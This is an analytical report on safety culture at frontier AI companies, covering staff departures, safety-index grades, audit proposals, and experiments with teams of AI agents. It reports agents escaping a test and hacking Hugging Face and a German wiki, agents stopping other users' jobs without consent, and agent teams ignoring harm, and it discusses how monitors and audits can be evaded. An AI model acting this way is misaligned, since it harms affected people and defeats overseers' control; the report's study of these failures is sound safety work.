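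Anthropic has had similar departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, before the company's flotation. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. He named no decision or release, so his letter is evidence of strain but not of any particular failure. A stock market listing could increase that strain, because outside shareholders may want faster releases than safety staff do. Listing also increases a company's legal risk if it misleads investors about safety, which could help the people who want problems written down.

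### Departures, reorganisations and dismissals

Some of the evidence about OpenAI comes from staff departures and team closures. Gizmodo lists the departures since Leike's. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for highly capable AI, left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year later. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Its former leader, Joshua Achiam, resigned that July, and Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of safety teams, resigned within days of him.

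Fast-growing companies lose people all the time, so this list of departures needs a baseline. Willison (2025) relays a figure from Calvin French-Owen, who spent just over a year at OpenAI while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. By the end, he was among the longest-serving 30% of staff. That is about 900 people, which suggests that roughly nine in ten of the original 1,000 had stayed. If turnover was that low, the departures of safety leaders look unusual. However, the figures are rounded, and leaders with scarce skills get more job offers than most employees. A better comparison would be with the heads of OpenAI's product and research teams over the same period.

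In August 2026 OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it was splitting up another safety team, the preparedness team, and assigning its work to senior staff in existing teams. The preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain.

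The two accounts conflict less than the headline suggests. Both describe several leaders who each cover one type of risk, and they differ mainly over whether this still amounts to a team. The arrangement could work well, because specialists who sit close to the research learn about problems sooner. It could also weaken independent checking if the people who assess a risk come to depend on colleagues who want to ship the product. Reporting to a head of safety protects against that, provided she has no launch targets. Neither account gives the work's staffing and computing power before and after the change, which would be more informative than what the arrangement is called.

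The Wall Street Journal reported on 2 October that OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, in breach of its policies. Achiam replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved matters a great deal. That is sensible. A frontier developer has to protect its secrets, partly for safety reasons, but colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong may keep their own worries to themselves. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

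### Interviews with ethics and safety staff

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 technology workers, mostly people whose job was to bring ethical considerations into product development. They found three main obstacles: product launches took priority, ethical concerns were hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships and knowledge that the work relied on. As a result, people who raised concerns did so at considerable personal risk.

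These interviews predate every case in this section, and the obstacles interviewees described closely match the cases. Robinson complained about launches, GPT-4o's testers had no metric, and the dispute over the preparedness team is about a reorganisation. The match makes it less likely that the insiders' complaints are just personal grievances. It also suggests that the obstacles are common in technology companies, in which case they cannot explain why one frontier developer would be safer than another.

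Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and others in the industry and interviewed 21. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. What they could do about them depended on their own security, such as whether they could afford to lose the job, and on what their employers rewarded. Even engineers with strong bargaining power often failed to get a problem resolved. A formal right to object may therefore be less useful to an employee on a work visa than to a senior researcher with savings.

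People who agree to an hour-long interview about ethics at work probably have more to complain about than those who decline. Most of the interviewees also worked on issues such as fairness and privacy rather than the severe risks that safety teams at frontier developers work on. No published interview study covers enough staff at several of these developers to compare them.

### Who speaks and who publishes

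People who resign over safety are not typical of their colleagues. Satisfied employees seldom write about their company in outlets such as The Atlantic, so readers who know a company only through people who left will think worse of it than most of its staff do. Online commenters quoted by 爱范儿 want anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold, because they suspect that people develop principles after becoming rich.

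This is partly right, but it doesn't make the criticism false. Wealth may allow people to say what they had thought for years. It also gives some of those who stay a financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected at the time that this would cost him most of his family's wealth. That is a good reason to think he was sincere, though sincere people can still be wrong about how a company works.

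The companies' own accounts have the opposite bias. OpenAI did invite three outside researchers to study the Hugging Face incident, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why, but OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were outside its scope. OpenAI also set the dates the researchers could examine and could remove any non-public information, although they state that they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions.

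The investigators also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers, but object that the company that let the agents escape also chose the investigators and what they saw. By contrast, the NTSB did not need Uber's permission to examine the crash in Tempe.

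The timeline of what OpenAI's staff saw and did therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Its embarrassing parts are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored. The omissions are a bigger problem, because OpenAI has not explained what the team did after it saw the agents in May, or why the on-call staff let the test continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

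Another incident came to light only because two researchers were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents. In late August, they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on a German wiki for programmers. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks. OpenAI told Reuters that it had acted in good faith, and that the activity did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face incident because it was unrelated. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the technical report describes other episodes that OpenAI considers separate from the attack, including the break-in to its own systems, which it says it included to give a more complete account.

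In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. As with workplace injuries, comparing companies by the incidents they report could make the less safe one look safer, because the public hears only about incidents that a company both detects and discloses. If one company has 20 incidents a year, detects 80% of them and publishes 75% of those, the public hears about 12. If another has 40, detects 50% and publishes 10% of those, the public hears about two, so it appears six times safer despite having twice as many incidents.

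The same distortion affects what outsiders can learn about organisations. The public knows about the late-May sighting and the June decision because OpenAI published a 37-page report. A developer that released only two paragraphs might have missed more warnings, but its critics would not have known about any of them.

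## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can set up the same team of AI agents hundreds of times, change who is responsible for what and read every message. They can't rerun events at a real company, such as those at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, with a different chain of command. Experiments with agents are therefore the most direct tests of whether changing an organisation's design makes an AI system safer, although the organisations in them consist entirely of software.

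### One agent against nine

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who shared files but could not message each other. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

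In the main task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished software on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to write software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

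No software could both catch 95% of cases and stay within a budget of $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445. The budget pays for only 14 treatments, enough for half the cases even if the software never makes a mistake.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6.

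In a second task with a similar conflict, the agents built software to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, half of them misinformation, which tended to get more views. Teams again did worse than single agents, but this time the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a company can't predict how a team will behave by testing the model on its own, or even by testing the team on a different task.

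A weakness of the sepsis score is that software that treats everyone gets 100%, so the score partly measures which of two incompatible goals the agents gave up. Knowingly choosing to save money would be debatable, but most of these teams never saw what their software did to patients.

### Diffusion of responsibility

"Diffusion of responsibility" is psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. To look for it among agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished software on real data, saw it fail patients and tried to fix it. The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation.

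On average, only 27% of the plain teams' sepsis runs included an agent that saw the software was failing patients. With Mythos Preview, teams tested less than single agents did, found harm less often and were less likely to fix what they found. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent.

Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours could account for 84% of the gap. On the news task, they accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance.

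The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so working in a team caused the lower scores. They did not assign the testing, and agents that were more cautious for some other reason might have both tested more and written safer software. The model that read the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results well but the news results poorly.

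The coders were keeping to their assignments, as developers train models to do. Users usually want this, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face show the danger of straying from an assignment. But if every agent keeps to its own part, nobody checks the work as a whole.

### What helped the teams

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. They gave teams a group chat. They required a dedicated reviewer, a fellow coder or the manager to approve each piece of work, and then repeated this with reviewers told to look for safety problems. They told every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system, or told coders to pass any concern to the manager.

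They also had the manager appoint one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. In another version, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. The table gives the average gain over a plain team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
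| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Only the combination of a lead and a specification worked reliably, though it still left an 8-point gap on the news task with Opus 4.6. The lead alone raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 79 points but had no effect on Opus 4.1's. The specification did not increase testing, so it probably helped by making each coder's own decisions more cautious.

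None of the forms of review reliably closed the gap, and neither did making everyone responsible. The second result is more surprising because those coders also had instructions to fix any safety problem they saw in anyone's work. The safety lead probably did better because checking the whole system was its own assignment.

An earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), suggests why review failed. Its reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although the reviewer had itself written a more balanced algorithm.

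Shen's team also had agents write business proposals for clients, some of whom made unethical requests. Agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no reply, and their teammates then stopped writing to them. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated this task with Opus 4.1 and added an ethics lead from outside the chain of command. Teams with this lead wrote proposals that scored better on ethics than a single agent's, and adding a written specification improved them further.

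### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in those teams had a common goal, whereas Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and have to share something. They compared one coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could exchange messages in only some of these teams.

The experiments used 77 scenarios in four settings. In the first, agents working for researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers' agents queued to merge corrections into shared software before a deadline. In the third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where getting one meant moving someone else's routine visit. In the fourth, agents acting as personal assistants arranged a meal or trip for a group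 in which one user had a particular request, sometimes for a medical reason.

The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient losing out.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the team |
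|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | Telling agents the order of priority |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
| Group meals and trips | Met the request about twice as often as the team | See left | Making agents read their messages before paying |

In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so a good result for the group may come with bad treatment of individual users.

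Letting agents message each other did not reliably help here either. Without messages, Opus 5 teams achieved only 7% of the possible value in the computing setting. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81%) than with them (about 70%). In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew all the relevant facts, so missing information was often not the problem.

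With stricter instructions, the clinic teams successfully booked 95% of patients, compared with 84% for the coordinator. The comparison is not quite fair, since the coordinator's figure comes from runs without those instructions, but it shows that giving each user an agent need not be worse.

A lead helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to the group bookings when only the lead could pay. Those bookings often failed because the agent paid before the user's request reached it, although another agent had nearly always sent the request. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 bookings, 46% succeeded with no change and 47% with a lead. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. Like the two-key lock after Chernobyl, the block did not rely on anyone's judgement.

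### High-reliability principles for agents

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, propose building agent systems on the five principles of high-reliability organisations. For a team of coding agents, they suggest the following:

- Preoccupation with failure: reward agents mainly when the whole program runs, and less for individual steps.
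- Reluctance to simplify: accept a change only after running it.
- Sensitivity to operations: have several agents examine the critical parts of the code, for instance by debating them.
- Commitment to resilience: give one agent the sole job of finding and correcting bugs.
- Deference to expertise: let agents refuse the head agent's orders through negotiation, especially when a task is unsafe.

The last two are sensible and resemble remedies that researchers have tried. The first is an odd way to apply its principle, because an agent rewarded for a working program has little reason to report the small errors that the principle is about.

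Xian and colleagues, who ran no experiment, think the principles need all of these changes in one system. No published experiment appears to have compared such a system with an ordinary one. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a design that "embodies" the five principles, but it counts a consensus of several agents as deference to expertise, even though the other agents can outvote the one that knows best.

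The closest thing to a trial in real use comes from the company Isotopes AI. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) gave critic agents a veto over other agents' work and examined 522 sessions with the company's system. They report that the system caught over 90% of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%. Their design is based on several imperfect layers of defence, not the five principles, and they measured correct answers rather than safety. Still, their critics seem to have done better than Srinivasan's reviewers, possibly because the critics judged work against criteria set in advance. The company also recommends mixing models from different developers.

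### Other models and real work

Some form of the problem also appears in models other than Claude. Paliskara and colleagues tested models from three developers, and coordinators generally did better than teams. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a bystander effect in Claude, Gemini and GPT models over 22,500 interactions, although these simulated the presence of other agents instead of using working teams.

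The safety gap that Srinivasan and colleagues measured is less general. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two GPT models, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the team's procedures. The gap Shen and colleagues measured on sepsis almost vanished with Claude Opus 4.5, but the gap in Srinivasan's experiment was large again with Opus 4.6. A company should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

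The evidence for the remedies is even narrower, because both Srinivasan's team and Paliskara's tested them only on Claude. Authority might also make a team's output worse, according to Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), who changed a single line of authority in a team of agents in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), putting one agent in charge of building a computer game made little difference. Neither experiment gave the leader the specific job of checking safety, so the results are stronger evidence against leaders in general than against safety leads.

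Nobody has published a comparison of these arrangements on real work where mistakes harm people. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the underlying problem also occurs outside simulations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no current evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop what the others were doing.

The results are already good enough for a company that deploys teams of agents to act on. The company should test the whole team as well as the model, make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished work, and give every agent a written specification. These steps are cheap to try. The company should not count a second agent's approval as an independent check.

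### Agents as a model of human organisations

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to varying culture as well as design. The researchers gave agents from six developers 210 tasks, and changed how the supervisor treated them, what their peers encouraged and what their stored memories contained. Replacing a supportive supervisor with a hostile one raised the share of runs with unsafe behaviour by 43 percentage points, and replacing careful peers with reckless ones raised it by 40. The hostile supervisor also asked agents to skip approvals or disclose restricted material, so some of the 43-point rise was due to obedience, which makes it weaker evidence for theories of safety culture than it looks.

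Luo and colleagues found that when an agent had hostile memories, adding a supportive supervisor and careful peers increased unsafe behaviour by 14.5 points. This result doesn't fit human psychology. They point out that theories about people rely on resentment and a sense of injustice, which they say agents do not have.

Agents also have no careers, friendships or fear of reprisal. An agent acting as safety lead can rewrite the work of eight other agents without risking a promotion, so its success may overstate what a human safety officer could achieve with the same powers.

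The failure of peer review, on the other hand, may understate how well review works among people, because copies of one model share blind spots. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Suppose a coder misses 10% of faults. A reviewer who also misses 10%, independently of the coder, would let about 1% through, while an exact copy of the coder might let through the full 10%. Human colleagues fall somewhere in between, so review among them should work better than it did among these agents.

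The agents that ignored their colleagues' ethical concerns may tell us the most about human organisations. Listening carried no risk for them, which suggests that dividing up work can be enough to make a group ignore a warning. If the same is true of people, protecting whistleblowers from retaliation will not be enough, and someone must also be responsible for following up their reports. But language models learn from human writing, so the agents may only have been imitating how people behave in offices.

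## Outside ratings and audits of AI companies

Outsiders now try to grade AI companies on, among other things, whether they follow up their employees' reports. Most rely on what companies publish or choose to disclose. A few auditors have had limited access inside companies, and some researchers want auditors to see much more.

### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed public grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from policies, technical reports, benchmark results and news stories, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned.

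Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Returned questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B | Yes |
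| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | Yes, without the whistleblowing section |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The governance and accountability category has four indicators: the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and whether staff seem able to report problems safely. On legal structure, the reviewers read about Anthropic's trust and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the entry is little more than "for-profit company".

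Small differences between grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C, but a C+ starts at 2.3 and it scored 2.28. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had put OpenAI a full letter higher, its overall score would have risen by about 0.03, enough to keep the C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell how much the reviewers disagreed. (The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too wide to explain this way.)

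A few indicators also reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. Under information sharing, companies get credit for returning the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which opposes developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### How a whistleblowing policy becomes a grade

To rate the quality of whistleblowing policies, the institute's staff scored 29 items from 0 to 10. They took most of the items from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some about AI. A company scored zero on any item for which they found no information. For OpenAI, the process went like this:

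1. Staff read the company's public policy on raising concerns and its questionnaire answers.
2. They gave it 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days, 3 for having an impartial person receive them, and 0 for letting anonymous reporters and investigators write to each other securely.
3. They averaged the items in each group, which gave 8 for reporting channels, 7 for protection from retaliation and 6 for investigations. The overall average was 5.4.
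4. The reviewers considered the 5.4 alongside the other three indicators and gave OpenAI a C for the whole domain.

Google scored slightly higher, at 5.6, although Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. The score relies on Google's questionnaire answers, which the institute could not verify. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy and scored 0.5. A low score may therefore reflect a bad policy or just an unpublished one.

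The scores can also leave out duties that come from outside the policy. Anthropic scored zero on the requirement to tell whistleblowers within three months what it is doing about their report, although California's SB 53 already gives some of its employees a right to monthly updates.

The final grades depend on more than policy text. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored almost the same for policy quality but received a B, a C− and a C for the domain. Reviewers wrote that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, and they marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

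This partly answers the criticism that ratings reward paperwork, but reviewers can only penalise conduct that has become public. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation, and reviewers disagreed about whether to give the companies credit for that. The institute concedes that its method may undervalue "hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks more mechanically. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern that process. Fixed weights make the scores easier to reproduce than a panel's judgement, but people still have to choose the weights.

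In its July 2025 ratings, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 Index has the same top two, but this is weaker confirmation than a fully independent rating would give. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence for the Index's safety frameworks domain, and only the scoring was separate.

A company could raise its SaferAI score by adding a paragraph on staff surveys to its framework, even if it never ran one. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already noted a persistent gap between companies' published governance frameworks and what they do. Neither rating certifies how safely a model behaves in use.

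### Audits with inside access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting independent auditors examine what AI companies keep private. It sets out four levels of assurance, which describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, now leads an institute that promotes such audits.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees of the organisation | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
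|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements, key staff | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Decision records, escalation logs, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems in anything not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | Any decision or process, and internal messages about safety as staff write them | Very sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
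| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus unannounced inspections and interviews at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

Auditors also get deeper access to the technology at each level. At level 1 they mostly query the model from outside, with some safeguards switched off. At level 2 they rerun some of the company's own tests, and at level 3 they can inspect the inside of every model. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first level 1 audits. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if investment began soon.

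Advocates of company-wide audits argue that an audit of a single model can be accurate and still mislead, because a company's best-known product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. These audits examine culture as part of governance. An auditor who knows who wrote a document and what the writer stood to gain can judge how far to trust it. If interviews reveal a habit of cutting corners in one area, the auditor knows to look for technical faults there.

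But the proposal includes a formal assessment of safety culture only at level 3, and its description of that level doesn't specify a method. At the levels companies could use now, an auditor would learn about culture mostly while examining other things. Brundage's team also classify culture as slow to change, and so consider an in-depth review once or twice a year enough. That may be true for a nuclear plant, but OpenAI tripled its staff in about a year, and a company where most people are new could change its habits between reviews.

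The events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show what each level of audit might add. A level 1 auditor would probably have missed the alert of 27 June, because testing a model from outside doesn't show what on-call staff decide. A level 2 auditor could have found it in the escalation logs, but only by sampling the right weeks, and perhaps only after the breach. Only a level 3 auditor would have been reading the messages at the time.

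Who pays the auditor also matters. Brundage's team want fees that do not depend on the result, but they admit that an auditor hoping for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. They want researchers to find ways of paying auditors that avoid this incentive. Illinois's SB 315 includes a requirement for independent audits, so some may soon be compulsory.

### Peer review in American nuclear power

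The American nuclear industry has done something similar for over 40 years. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the electricity companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, watches operators and maintenance crews at work, reads records, interviews people at all levels and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also ran the 2010 survey of safety culture that Morrow and colleagues compared with plants' performance.

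The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential and cannot shut a plant, but companies have other reasons to act on its findings. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that the companies police each other because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against them all. Chief executives learn each other's grades at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, backs up this system.

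The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and limits of peer review. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO can't take credit for the whole drop, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, owners replaced equipment, and operators gained experience. Every plant joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. INPO's visits also didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining.

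The lack of competition among electricity companies helped INPO. Most were regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by showing a visitor from another company how they ran a plant. Frontier AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival would learn valuable secrets. Independent auditors avoid that problem but lack some of the expertise that makes peers hard to fool.

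### The industry's planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. By early December, there had been no public report of a launch.

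李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists the planned tasks of an AI safety organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly working to set up: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, turning companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, and accrediting auditors. The working group had not settled who could join, or whether the organisation would run its own tests alongside the US government's testing centre. The group did not expect Meta and many developers of open models to face the first round of evaluations.

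The planned standards authority is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. Nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). This is the most important gap in the plan. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, most of whom cannot deal with the public unless they belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. The three companies first wanted federal oversight for the new body too, but dropped the idea when a draft executive order stalled.

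*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a White House plan under which the director of national intelligence may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Permission alone would not give that organisation power over a company that refused to join or ignored its findings.

### Can a company stage an audit?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often turn into rituals. Because the work itself is hard to judge, auditors check the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations then put effort into producing what auditors can check, and people feel reassured without learning much more.

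Anthropic's yearly outside review and ISO/IEC 42001 certification both check procedures rather than outcomes. A company can do well on such checks without becoming safer. Ontario hospitals reported near-perfect use of surgical checklists, but surgical deaths and complications did not fall significantly after the checklists were introduced.

Defenders of deeper audits reply that companies would find it harder to stage interviews, unannounced visits and incident logs. Interviews do make common habits hard to hide, as long as the company does not pick the interviewees. Suppose 30% of staff know that colleagues skip a safety check, and half of those would admit it in confidence. An auditor who interviews 20 people chosen at random has about a 96% chance of hearing about it. If only 1% know, the chance falls to about 10%. Interviews would therefore probably reveal that staff routinely dismiss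 alerts, but could easily miss a single bad decision known to one team.

Staff can still change their behaviour during an unannounced inspection. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared deaths at nearly 2,000 American hospitals in weeks when accreditation inspectors arrived unannounced with deaths in the surrounding weeks. Among patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Staff evidently took more care once the inspectors had arrived, so the inspectors saw slightly better care than usual. The small difference suggests that unannounced visits still give a fairly accurate picture of normal care.

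Logs are the most promising of the three, because they show an auditor what happened before anyone expected an audit. Uber's unwatched video of its drivers, for instance, could have shown an outsider the problem before the crash in Tempe. But staff may put less in the incident log if they know an auditor will read it. An auditor can check for this by comparing the log with records that software makes automatically. If a monitor flagged 400 actions by AI agents last month and the incident log has two entries, the auditor should ask who looked at the other 398.

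## How the claim could be tested on AI systems in use

An auditor can find what share of a monitor's flags somebody followed up by comparing the flags with the incident log. That share was the only difference between the two hypothetical companies with identical monitors. No frontier developer appears to have published its own figure. Collecting it would be fairly easy, since software records both the flags and the responses, but deciding what else to count and whom to compare is harder.

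### What to count

A workable test would track four things:

- Serious incidents per unit of use, where a unit might be a thousand tasks that agents complete. This counts the harm itself, so it is a lagging indicator.
- Near misses per unit of use, such as an agent's attempt to delete a customer's data that a filter blocked.
- The time between an alert and the first action by someone with the authority to act.
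- The share of known faults that the company fixes before release.

Near misses, response times and fixed faults are leading indicators because a company can measure them before any harm occurs, but they are also easier to fake. Staff can cut response times by dismissing every alert within a minute, and a team that barely looks for faults will know of very few and can fix them all. Someone outside the team should therefore check a sample of the dismissed alerts, and outside testers should supply part of the list of known faults.

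Public counts of AI incidents aren't adjusted for how much AI is used. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. If use doubled in 2025, incidents per unit of use fell by 22%. If it grew by only a fifth, the rate rose by 29%. Use has certainly grown. ComplexDiscovery cites the index's estimate that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. But that estimate doesn't measure how many hours agents spent with access to someone's database.

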